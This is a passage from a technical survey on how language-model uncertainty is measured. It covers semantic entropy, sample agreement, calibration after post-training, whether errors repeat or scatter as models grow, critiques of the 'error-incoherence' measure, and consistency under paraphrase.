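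Suppose the seven correct answers consist of four that read "Canberra" and three that read "It's Canberra". Without grouping, the entropy would be 1.28, which exaggerates the model's uncertainty. The four possible outcomes for Australia's capital from the start of the report come out as follows:

| The ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Canberra 10 | 0 |
| Sydney 10 | 0 |
| Canberra 7, Sydney 2, Melbourne 1 | 0.80 |
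| Sydney 6, Canberra 3, Melbourne 1 | 0.90 |

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how much they vary, on six open models and five sets of questions. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The result hardly changed between models of 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

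The method can group answers incorrectly. In one case, some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. These answers were compatible, but the method treated the model as uncertain.

The method targets "confabulations", which the researchers define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. They exclude systematic failures of reasoning and errors that a model has learned from false training data. They say the method doesn't guarantee factuality because it doesn't help with systematically bad outputs. In the second row of the table, for example, ten wrong answers of "Sydney" score the same as ten correct answers of "Canberra". The good average result therefore indicates that many of the errors made by models of the time were arbitrary.

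Agreement still ranks answers well in newer models. Using eight samples per problem, Althoubi measured these AUROCs for two sizes of Qwen3:

| | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, reasoning on | 0.918 | 0.939 |
| MATH-500, reasoning off | 0.952 | 0.956 |
| Four other benchmarks, reasoning on | 0.805 | 0.830 |
| Four other benchmarks, reasoning off | 0.869 | 0.893 |

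Agreement predicted correctness slightly better for the larger model in every row, and reasoning made it slightly less predictive at both sizes. The effect of reasoning is tentative, since it reversed on two of the five benchmarks and Althoubi doesn't claim that it holds between different models.

On multiple-choice tests, these scores can't reach 1 because some correct answers are lucky guesses. Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, correctly answered 38.6% of GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. If it could reliably answer a share *K* of the questions and guessed the rest at random, then *K* + (1 − *K*)/4 = 0.386, which makes *K* about 18%. More than half of its correct answers would then be luck, and nothing in the model's output could distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi calculates that the best possible AUROC in this case is 0.735.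 Agreement reached 0.605, which is a less poor result against that limit than against 1.

### What post-training does to calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation for why base models are well calibrated. Suppose that on some group of questions, a model gives its most frequent answer 70% of the time, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from that answer would improve the model's predictions of text, and training tends to find such simple improvements. The argument works only if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how often it will reach each answer. It can't do this when it reasons at length first. On grade-school mathematics, base models became underconfident when they reasoned before answering. Their most frequent answer was almost always right, but it was often only slightly more common than the next.

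Post-training replaces text prediction with other goals. Ding cites OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the usual historical reference, for the finding that calibration can get worse after training on human feedback. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and one trained further on example replies were fairly well calibrated. The third, which was also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, was significantly miscalibrated.

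Rewarding correct answers can make a model agree with itself more often without making its majority answer more accurate. Suppose that, on a set of questions, a model's most common answer has a 60% chance of being right and its second most common has a 40% chance. If the model gives the two answers in those proportions, it is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. The average reward is higher if it always gives the most common answer, because it is then right 60% of the time. Agreement rises from 60% to 100% and the accuracy of single answers rises from 52% to 60%, but the majority answer is still right 60% of the time. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that training for the highest average reward can leave a model with most of its probability on a single output.

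Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that reinforcement learning with rewards based on automatically checked answers makes models too confident in wrong answers. They found that the changes that raise accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration, so they trained for the two goals separately. Their method matched the accuracy of standard training with better calibration.

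Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead have the model state a confidence *q* with each answer and add a scoring rule to the reward. One well-known rule charges a penalty of (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and *q*² for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

which is smallest when *q* = *p*, so honesty pays. In their experiments ordinary reinforcement learning hurt calibration and the new reward improved it. A model trained this way may still repeat one answer every time, but it can attach a confidence of 60% to it.

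*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that released reasoning models were generally overconfident, and all of those it tested scored below 40% on SimpleQA. Newer models seem better calibrated in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which reports expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. This error fell from 0.169 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.110 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.096 for Sonnet 4.6. Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an error of 0.344, compared with 0.086 for the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. A human tester did better than any of the models. Heavily post-trained models can evidently be fairly well calibrated, but good confidence scores don't show that a model's repeated answers are true.

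### Guessing, and repeating the guess

A model can also decline to answer when it would otherwise have to guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions in six fields, tests for this by penalising wrong answers more than declining to answer. The firm argues that most benchmarks encourage guessing because they don't penalise wrong answers.

Artificial Analysis uses "hallucination rate" to measure how often a model guesses when it can't answer a question correctly. In November 2025, the company found that all but three models were more likely to give a made-up answer to a difficult question than a correct one. A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. On a later leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate at 1%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at 67%.

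A hallucination rate measures how often a model makes up an answer when it doesn't know the right one, but not whether resampling would expose the guess. Suppose two models both guess on half of the questions they can't answer. Asked ten times who won an obscure prize, the first names ten different people, while the second names the same wrong person every time. Their hallucination rates are equal, but resampling exposes only the first model's guessing.

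Chatbot users often ask the same question again on another day. To imitate this, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in 2026, its staff checked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, on topics from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. In a handful of cases the chatbots were clearly inconsistent, and one failed to give a coherent answer.

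Other errors might well have recurred if a user asked again. Some chatbots presented outdated information as current, or described rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Changes in answers from day to day are also harder to interpret than changes between samples, because a company may have updated its chatbot or the facts may have changed.

### What a correlation across questions leaves out

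In most of these results, a model's high-agreement answers are right more often than its low-agreement ones, but they can still be unreliable. Ding analysed 265,000 samples that 53 members of a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question in each run. Agreement and correctness were positively correlated in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, with coefficients from 0.20 to 0.59.

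On GPQA Diamond, the largest model, gpt-4.1, reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, but its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Its error rate over all cases was 52%, so accepting only high-agreement answers would have lowered the error rate by only 4 percentage points. For gpt-4.1-mini with chain-of-thought prompting, the same rule cut the error rate from 42% to 28%. The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't log the exact model versions, but a smaller run with fixed versions showed a difference between the two models in the same direction.

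An average gain from voting can also hide losses on many problems. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, a vote of 64 samples raised the average accuracy of the small model Qwen2.5-7B on GPQA Diamond from 34.2% to 36.9%. Voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the problems, by as much as 47 points, but a few large gains outweighed the losses. On the problems where its samples agreed most, Qwen's majority answer was correct 52.5% of the time. Llama-3-8B's majority answer was correct 28.6% of the time on its highest-agreement problems, less often than on its lowest-agreement problems.

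The same study measured how strongly Qwen preferred the option it chose over the next best. Over the whole benchmark, very strong preferences were about six percentage points more common in right answers than in wrong ones. Among different answers to the same question, the difference disappeared. A signal like this can help to sort easy questions from hard ones, but not to choose between answers to the same question.

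Models sometimes give the same wrong answer every time they are asked. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) drew three extra answers per trivia question from a DeepSeek model and from Claude Sonnet. Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet. But in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three extra answers matched the wrong answer. Sampling again often changed only the wording.

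## Repeated and scattered errors as models grow

Asking a model the same question again exposes an error only if the answer changes, so it matters whether errors vary more or less as models grow. Two studies seem to disagree about this, in large part because they measured different things. Tan and colleagues found that larger models make far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) found that on the hardest questions, variation between answers tends to account for a larger share of a bigger model's error.

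### Counting the errors that repeat

Tan and colleagues tested five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four sizes of Meta's Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion. The questions came from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions written by crowd workers. For each wrong greedy answer, the researchers drew the 15 further samples and compared their meanings with the method used for semantic entropy. Llama-3.1-70B marked the answers right or wrong, and a manual check of 300 marks found one mistake.

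The trend appeared in both families, though the number of self-consistent errors sometimes rose slightly. Under such a trend, unanimous answers can become more likely to be correct even though resampling reveals a smaller share of the remaining errors, as in the earlier example with 1,000 questions.

Because the definition requires all 15 samples to match the greedy answer, a small change in a model's probabilities can move an error from one class to the other. If each sample repeats a wrong greedy answer with a probability of 90%, all 15 will match it only 21% of the time. That rises to 46% of the time at a probability of 95%, and 86% at 99%. A model that became slightly more likely to repeat its mistakes would therefore show many more self-consistent errors, even though a user who asked two or three times would hardly notice the difference.

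The low temperature of 0.5 also raises the count. If a wrong one-token answer has a probability of 80% at temperature 1, and a single alternative has the other 20%, the wrong answer's probability at temperature 0.5 becomes 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or 94%. The chance that 15 samples all repeat it rises from about 4% to 40%. None of this explains the trend, since the same rule applied to every model size, but the count itself depends heavily on the settings.

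Other estimates of how often errors repeat vary widely. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B gave identical text in all ten samples for about 12% of its errors on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), the share of errors whose samples all have the same meaning ranges from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of financial documents. Repetition also depends on the type of question. In *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026), most errors on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, persisted when the prompt changed, while far more of the errors on the medical test Med-HALT looked like random guesses.

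*MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, provides some evidence from newer models. It poses each question with two different sets of documents. Google's Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to get one version wrong when it got the other wrong as when it got the other right. The ratio was 6.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 3.0 for a Mistral model. *MortarBench* concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs rather than chance.

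That conclusion is too strong, because questions of unequal difficulty produce the same pattern. A model might guess on a tenth of the questions and get half of those wrong, but get only 1% of the rest wrong. Even if its errors on the two versions of each question were independent, it would be about 12 times as likely to get one version wrong when it got the other wrong as when it got the other right. The ratio shows that errors cluster on certain questions, but not that the model repeats the same wrong answer.

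### Detectors and self-consistent errors

Tan and colleagues also tested whether existing methods can tell self-consistent errors from correct answers. They built one test set in which every error was self-consistent and another in which every error was inconsistent, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers across the two sets, so that the amount of training data couldn't explain a difference. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, where 0.5 is guessing:

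| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| The same, plus a second model's activations | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a second model's activations | 0.94 | 0.87 |

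Semantic entropy did best among the methods that need no training when errors were inconsistent, and worst when they were self-consistent. The definition of self-consistent errors nearly guarantees the poor result. If every error in the set has zero entropy, an error can look as uncertain as a correct answer but never more so. The AUROC is then half the share of correct answers that also have zero entropy, which can't exceed 0.5. Across four models and both question sets, the scores on self-consistent errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. The few above 0.5 are possible because a fresh set of samples can vary where the original set didn't.

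The results for probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, are more informative because the definition of self-consistent errors doesn't guarantee that a probe will fail on them. Probes trained and tested on the same question set scored 0.06 to 0.14 lower on self-consistent errors than on inconsistent ones, but still did much better than guessing.

Token probabilities can also help identify some errors when the sampled answers all agree. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, errors whose samples all agreed in meaning had higher median token-level uncertainty than correct answers on six of seven datasets. However, depending on the dataset, 21–56% of these errors looked more certain than the typical correct answer. On TruthfulQA, *Rethinking Hallucinations* found that all four detectors it compared were significantly related to whether answers were consistent, but none to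 whether they were correct.

To improve detection, Tan and colleagues added a second model. They feed the first model's answer to it, train another probe on the second model's activations, and combine the two scores:

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\, s_{\text{own}} + \lambda\, s_{\text{second}}$$

The weight *λ* is chosen on separate validation data. The second model only has to read the answer once, which takes much less compute than drawing more samples from both models. The idea relies on different models seldom making the same mistake. Llama-3.1-70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

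Adding a second model raised the same-dataset probe's score on self-consistent errors in all eight combinations of model and question set, by between 0.015 and 0.082. In a further test on answers by Qwen2.5-7B, the model's own probe scored 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised this to 0.845, and adding Llama-3.1-70B raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best weight was *λ* = 1, which ignores the first model's activations. Much of the improvement from a large second model may simply come from its greater knowledge.

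### Error-incoherence

Hägele and colleagues, most of them connected with the AI company Anthropic, started from a question about safety. They wanted to know whether advanced AI systems would fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. Their method divides a model's error on each question into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the share that comes from variance, summed over all questions *i*:

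$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \left(\text{bias}_i^2 + \text{variance}_i\right)}$$

A value of 0 means that every error is steady, and a value of 1 means that all the error comes from variation. (The first version of the paper called the measure just "incoherence".)

The Brier version, one of several ways to define the average answer, turns each answer into a list of numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. If a model answers Canberra seven times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once, its average is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), while the right answer, Canberra, is (1, 0, 0). The squared bias is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. The variance is 0.46, so error-incoherence is 0.46 / (0.14 + 0.46), or 77%.

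The main version uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Its average is a geometric mean, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, worked out what this amounts to when a model picks one option per sample. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, the original code replaces zero probabilities with about 10⁻¹², so each wrong sample adds roughly 27.6 to the error. That constant cancels out of the ratio. If *m* is the share of samples that give the modal answer and *r* is the share that are right, then

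$$\text{error-incoherence} \approx \frac{\sum_i (1-m_i)}{\sum_i (1-r_i)}$$

This is the number of samples that depart from the modal answer divided by the number that are wrong. For the four outcomes in the Australian example, the two versions give:

| The ten answers | Brier version | KL version |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra 10 | no error to divide | no error to divide |
| Sydney 10 | 0% | 0% |
| Canberra 7, Sydney 2, Melbourne 1 | 77% | 100% |
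| Sydney 6, Canberra 3, Melbourne 1 | 39% | 57% |

To study the effect of model size, the researchers tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, with reasoning turned on, on GPQA and on 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Each question got at least 30 answers, three after each of ten sets of worked examples, so the variance includes the effects of both changing the examples and random sampling. The researchers used how long the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about each question as a proxy for difficulty, and sorted the questions into equal groups on that basis.

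Accuracy rose with size in every group. Error-incoherence fell on the easiest questions, so the remaining errors were more consistent, and rose on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. Bias shrank at a similar rate in all the groups, but variance shrank more slowly on harder questions, and in the hardest group it shrank more slowly than bias. The pattern was similar for Google's Gemma 3 models. Llama 3 was an exception on MMLU, where its error-incoherence did not rise on the hardest questions. In their later summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between model intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent".

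They also trained tiny models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models reduced bias much faster than variance. The models ran without random sampling, and the variance came from different starting points. This experiment is a controlled test of the effect of model size, but its task is very different from answering questions.

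### Longer reasoning and averaging

Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions, and they describe this as their most robust finding. They tested Qwen3 and three leading models of 2025 (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini) on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety.

Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain the link between reasoning length and error-incoherence. To check this, the researchers split each question's samples at the median reasoning length. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer half had higher error-incoherence.

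*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this still doesn't show that long reasoning causes scattered errors. On many questions, a short argument may support only one or two of the answer options, while a long one can support more. The pattern would then come from the questions, and any model would show it.

Giving models larger reasoning budgets, which users set through the companies' software, had a different effect. It raised accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This fits better with Althoubi's finding that wrong answers match more often when reasoning is on. Turning reasoning on, allowing more of it, and observing that a model happened to reason at length are three different comparisons. Althoubi cites a 2025 experiment by Ghosal and colleagues in which forcing a model to continue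 past its natural stopping point made its answers more varied and less accurate.

Averaging has a more predictable effect. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the stated probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. In the Canberra example above, averaging 32 answers would cut the variance from 0.46 to about 0.014 but leave the squared bias at 0.14, so error-incoherence would drop from 77% to 9%.

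### Criticism of the ratio

The LessWrong user RobertM argued in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the measure has little to do with the usual meaning of incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, although it would hardly ever make a mistake. RobertM also noted that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of MMLU questions. In a reply, the researchers' side accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researchers later revised the paper.

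Graham and colleagues found a more technical problem when they scored invented sets of nine answers with the original code. A model that is right eight times out of nine on every question gets an error-incoherence of 100%, because its few errors are all departures from its usual answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine gets 12.5%, even though it strays from its usual answer just as often. Graham and colleagues mainly blame the geometric mean, but the Brier version gives 89% and 11% for the same two cases, so changing the average doesn't remove the problem.

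The same thing happens over a whole test. Unanimously wrong questions add to the denominator but not the numerator, which lowers a weak model's score. When a stronger model gets those questions right, its score rises even if it changes its answers less often. Graham and colleagues say this alone could produce the trend on hard questions.

They then applied four other measures to the original answers: the entropy of the answers, how often two samples disagree, how often a sample differs from the most common answer, and how often a model fails on a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in all three families. The results on GPQA were the same. Larger models therefore varied less on hard questions too, even where variation made up a larger share of their error.

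This reanalysis used the original models. Graham and colleagues also asked 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models, up to Claude Fable 5, each of 175 new questions 20 times. The models took the same position in all 20 answers on 71–94% of the questions. But the questions were mostly about values, safety and the model itself, so the result shows how consistent the models were but is little evidence of whether their factual errors repeat.

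### How both results can hold

The two groups' measures can move in different directions on the same answers. In an invented example, a small model answers 200 questions ten times each. On 50 of them it gives the same wrong answer every time. On the other 150 it gives one wrong answer six times, the right answer three times and another wrong answer once. A larger model still repeats its error on the 50 questions but improves on the 150, to ten right answers out of ten in one case and seven in another. The example assumes that the greedy answer is always the most frequent one and uses the KL version of error-incoherence.

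| | Small model | Larger model, 150 now always right | Larger model, 150 now right 7 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single sample | 22.5% | 75% | 52.5% |
| Self-consistent errors | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Inconsistent errors | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-consistent share of errors | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Samples that depart from the modal answer | 30% | 0% | 22.5% |
| Error-incoherence | 39% | 0% | 47% |

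As in the earlier examples, a constant number of self-consistent errors makes up a growing share of the total. In the middle column, error-incoherence falls to zero, an extreme form of what Hägele and colleagues saw on easy questions. In the last column it rises, as they saw on the hardest questions, although the model departs from its modal answer less often than before. Tan and colleagues examine only questions whose greedy answer is wrong, which excludes the 150 questions. Error-incoherence still includes the three wrong answers out of ten on each of these questions.

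The two studies agree on easy questions. SciQ and TriviaQA ask mostly for short facts, and there the scattered errors disappeared first, as variance did in the easy groups of MMLU. The studies disagree about hard questions that need long reasoning, which Tan and colleagues didn't test. The sources of randomness also differ. Tan and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and sampled at a low temperature, which makes answers repeat. Hägele and colleagues changed the worked examples and sampled Qwen3 at a temperature of 0.6, and both choices add variation.

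The rise on the hardest questions may also be partly due to how the researchers chose them. They picked the questions on which the largest model reasoned longest, and longer reasoning is associated with more variation. This could select questions on which the largest model in particular was inconsistent, though reasoning lengths were correlated across model sizes, which limits the effect. Reasoning length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. On GPQA, average length barely differed among the three hardest categories that human experts had assigned.

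Althoubi's data allow a comparison that avoids both the strict definition and the ratio. For each problem with at least two wrong answers in eight samples, Althoubi calculated the chance that two of the wrong answers match. The published figures for the two sizes of Qwen3 are:

| Benchmark | Reasoning off, 8 billion | Reasoning off, 32 billion | Reasoning on, 8 billion | Reasoning on, 32 billion |
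|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 38% | 30% | 51% | 49% |
| AIME | 14% | 10% | 26% | 19% |
| AMC | 22% | 16% | 25% | 59% |
| GPQA Diamond | 65% | 61% | 77% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro | 60% | 59% | 75% | 77% |

In eight of the ten comparisons by size, the larger model's wrong answers matched each other slightly less often. The largest exception, AMC with reasoning on, rests on very few problems. Turning reasoning on had a bigger effect than a fourfold increase in size. It raised the rate of matching by a median of 13 percentage points, and the rise remained when Althoubi compared only problems on which both modes made at least two errors. The comparison by size has no such control, so the larger model's errors may come from harder problems. Still, if newer models do repeat their mistakes more, the switch to reasoning may be a more likely cause than size.

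## Rewording, reformatting and translating the question

A model that answers Sydney ten times out of ten to "What is the capital of Australia?" might answer Canberra to "Which city is Australia's capital?" Changing the wording, layout or language of a question can therefore expose errors that repeating the same question would miss. The test only works if the question's meaning stays the same. A prompt that adds the user's own opinion, for instance, gives the model new information, so a different answer isn't a failure of paraphrase consistency.

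In 2021 Elazar and colleagues published ParaRel, a collection of fill-in-the-blank facts, each phrased in several ways, and found that the language models of the time often gave different answers when the wording changed. In 2023 Sclar and colleagues showed that trivial formatting changes could shift a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models became more stable across phrasings as they grew and as developers trained them to follow instructions, although some areas of instability remained.

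Total scores now seem to change much less, at least when only the wording changes. Among the 13 models that Faghih and colleagues tested in 2026, rewording typically changed accuracy by no more than 5 points, and never by more than 7.3. Recent studies also look at individual questions, where results are less stable.

### Stable scores and unstable answers

Faghih and colleagues drew 2,781 questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and MATH-500 (a set of competition mathematics problems). GPT-4.1-mini reworded each question by either restructuring the sentence or changing its tone, for example to formal or casual. The researchers discarded a paraphrase if it shared 80% or more of its words with the original, if GPT-4.1-mini judged that its meaning differed, or if a separate model did not find that the two versions implied each other. Five people checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with this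 procedure on 92–98% of them, depending on the benchmark.

A model's accuracy can stay almost the same even when the grades on many individual questions change. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the questions correctly in their original wording and 38.4% by majority vote across the wordings. But the vote turned 11.3% of its right answers wrong and 7.2% of its other answers right. These changes nearly cancel out because each affects a little over 4% of all the questions. In the most extreme case, Qwen3-1.7B had the same accuracy on TruthfulQA both ways, but its grade changed on 23.1% of the questions.

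An answer is somewhat more likely to be right if its grade stays the same when the question is reworded, at least for GPT-4.1. On TruthfulQA, 23% of the questions it got right in the original wording received mixed grades across the wordings, compared with 54% of the others. A rough estimate from the published rates is that GPT-4.1 was right on about 84% of TruthfulQA questions when every wording received the same grade, compared with 76% overall. The figures are 41% and 38% on SimpleQA, and 95% and 94% on GSM8K. These gains look small partly because ten different wrong answers all count as "incorrect" and therefore as agreement, so a user who required identical answers would do better.

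Paraphrases that change a question's meaning can also make a consistent model look inconsistent. On GSM8K, where the human checkers agreed with the filtering least often (92.4%), each question had an average of 8.4 paraphrases. If 5% of the paraphrases were faulty, and these were spread randomly across questions, about 35% of the questions would have at least one faulty version. GPT-4.1 answered 94% of the original questions correctly but only 70% correctly in every wording. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and the two largest Qwen3 models scored within about two points of that 70%. A small rate of faulty paraphrases could limit all five models to similar scores.

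The researchers tested for this by also requiring GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase. The share of questions on which a model's original grade differed from its majority grade fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. For the smallest Qwen3 model it hardly changed, going from 17.7% to 18.8%. The gap between being right once and being right in every wording remained substantial under the stricter filter. Still, up to half of the inconsistency measured in strong models with the looser filter may have come from faulty paraphrases.

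### Larger models, and models that decline to answer

The six sizes of Qwen3 allow the cleanest comparison across scale. In this table, a question has mixed results if the answers to its different wordings did not all receive the same grade. The models ran without reasoning, and the last two columns refer to the original wording.

| Parameters | GSM8K, mixed results | SimpleQA, mixed results | SimpleQA, declined to answer | SimpleQA, correct |
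|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.6% | 8.2% | 90.3% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 47.2% | 62.4% | 1.1% |
| 4 billion | 23.1% | 43.1% | 48.5% | 1.7% |
| 8 billion | 20.8% | 35.6% | 49.0% | 3.0% |
| 14 billion | 17.2% | 38.5% | 24.8% | 5.0% |
| 32 billion | 16.5% | 35.5% | 28.0% | 4.2% |

On GSM8K, mixed results (right in some wordings, wrong in others) become rarer with every increase in model size, but the exact rates are doubtful. The largest model got 94.2% of the original questions right, so at most 5.8% can be wrong in every wording. It got 67.9% right in every wording, which leaves at least 26% with mixed results, not the reported 16.5%. A more detailed breakdown by Faghih and colleagues implies mixed results on about 65% of questions for the smallest model and 29% for the largest. These rates are arithmetically consistent and show a similar decline.

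Part of this decline follows from accuracy alone, since a model that is nearly always right has little room to vary.

SimpleQA shows no such trend. The smallest model appears the most consistent there, but it got nothing right. It declined to answer 90% of the original questions and 96% of the reworded ones, and a score that counts refusals as answers will rate a model that always declines as perfectly consistent. Refusals also raise the score of Llama-3.1-8B, which declined 96% of the SimpleQA questions and had mixed results on only 4%. GPT-4.1 declined 12% and had mixed results on 30%, yet it answered 38% of the questions correctly, compared with about 1% for Llama-3.1-8B.

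Declining to answer may well be better than guessing, but it doesn't show whether a model's beliefs are stable. The Qwen3 models got at most 5% of SimpleQA right, so nearly all of their mixed results must be switches between a wrong answer and no answer. The SimpleQA column therefore mostly measures how consistently each model decides whether to guess.

Faghih and colleagues asked models to paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it, and six of the seven models gave more correct answers. But GPT-3.5 declined far less often when it paraphrased, so its correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%, and GPT-4.1's rose slightly, from 44% to 45%. Most of the gain in weaker models seems to come from guessing more, rather than from recalling knowledge that the original wording failed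 to elicit.

Reasoning made answers more consistent under rewording mainly on questions that required working something out. With reasoning on, the share of MATH-500 questions on which Qwen3-32B's original and majority grades differed fell from 6.2% to 2.1%. On SimpleQA, that share rose from 15.0% to 20.5%, and it rose for four of the six model sizes. Longer reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned. But reasoning also changed how often the models declined to answer, so these SimpleQA figures have the same weakness as the others.

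### Wrong in different ways

Grading answers only as right, wrong or declined hides changes from one wrong answer to another. A model that answers Sydney, then Melbourne, then Perth is graded wrong three times and appears consistent. On the two mathematics benchmarks, Faghih and colleagues also compared the numerical answers. For the smallest Qwen3 model on GSM8K, two randomly chosen wordings of a question received different grades 23% of the time but different numbers 42% of the time. For the largest model, these figures were 9% and 11%, so the grades hid much less.

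These rates make it possible to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question match, which the study doesn't report. Let *w* be the share of answers that are wrong, *g* the chance that two wordings get different grades, and *v* the chance that they get different numbers. Both answers are wrong with probability *w* − *g*/2, and they are wrong in different ways with probability *v* − *g*. So

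$$\text{share of wrong pairs that match} = 1 - \frac{v-g}{w-g/2}$$

For the smallest model, *w* is 0.417, which gives 1 − 0.19/0.302, or about 37%. The full series is:

| Qwen3 parameters | Wrong answers on GSM8K | Wrong pairs that match (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 42% | 37% |
| 1.7 billion | 23% | 52% |
| 4 billion | 14% | 64% |
| 8 billion | 13% | 73% |
| 14 billion | 11% | 69% |
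| 32 billion | 11% | 70% |

The estimates are rough because the published rates have only two decimals, and the true figure for the largest model could be from about 56% to 84%. The measure can also draw the same wording twice, which inflates the match rate at every size. Even so, the difference between the smallest models and the rest is too large to come from rounding. Larger models made far fewer errors, but the errors they did make were more likely to repeat the same wrong number when the question was reworded.

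The rise stops at about 8 billion parameters. This fits Althoubi's data on repeated sampling, where wrong answers from the 32-billion-parameter model matched each other no more often than those from the 8-billion-parameter model.

Some of the matches may come from faults in the test rather than in the model, which would be less worrying. If a paraphrase accidentally changes a problem so that the right answer is 12 instead of 15, a capable model will answer 12 and be marked wrong. Two paraphrases with the same fault would then produce two matching "errors". Mistakes in the answer key would have the same effect. Both kinds of fault would account for a larger share of the recorded errors in strong models, which make few errors of their own.

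### Models that always choose the same option

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) compared accuracy with paraphrase consistency in 34 models. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. It was told to avoid negations, because negations would have tested logic as well as wording. On average, models gave the same answer to all six versions of 70–85% of the questions. Most models did worse on the paraphrases than on the originals, but their ranking barely changed.

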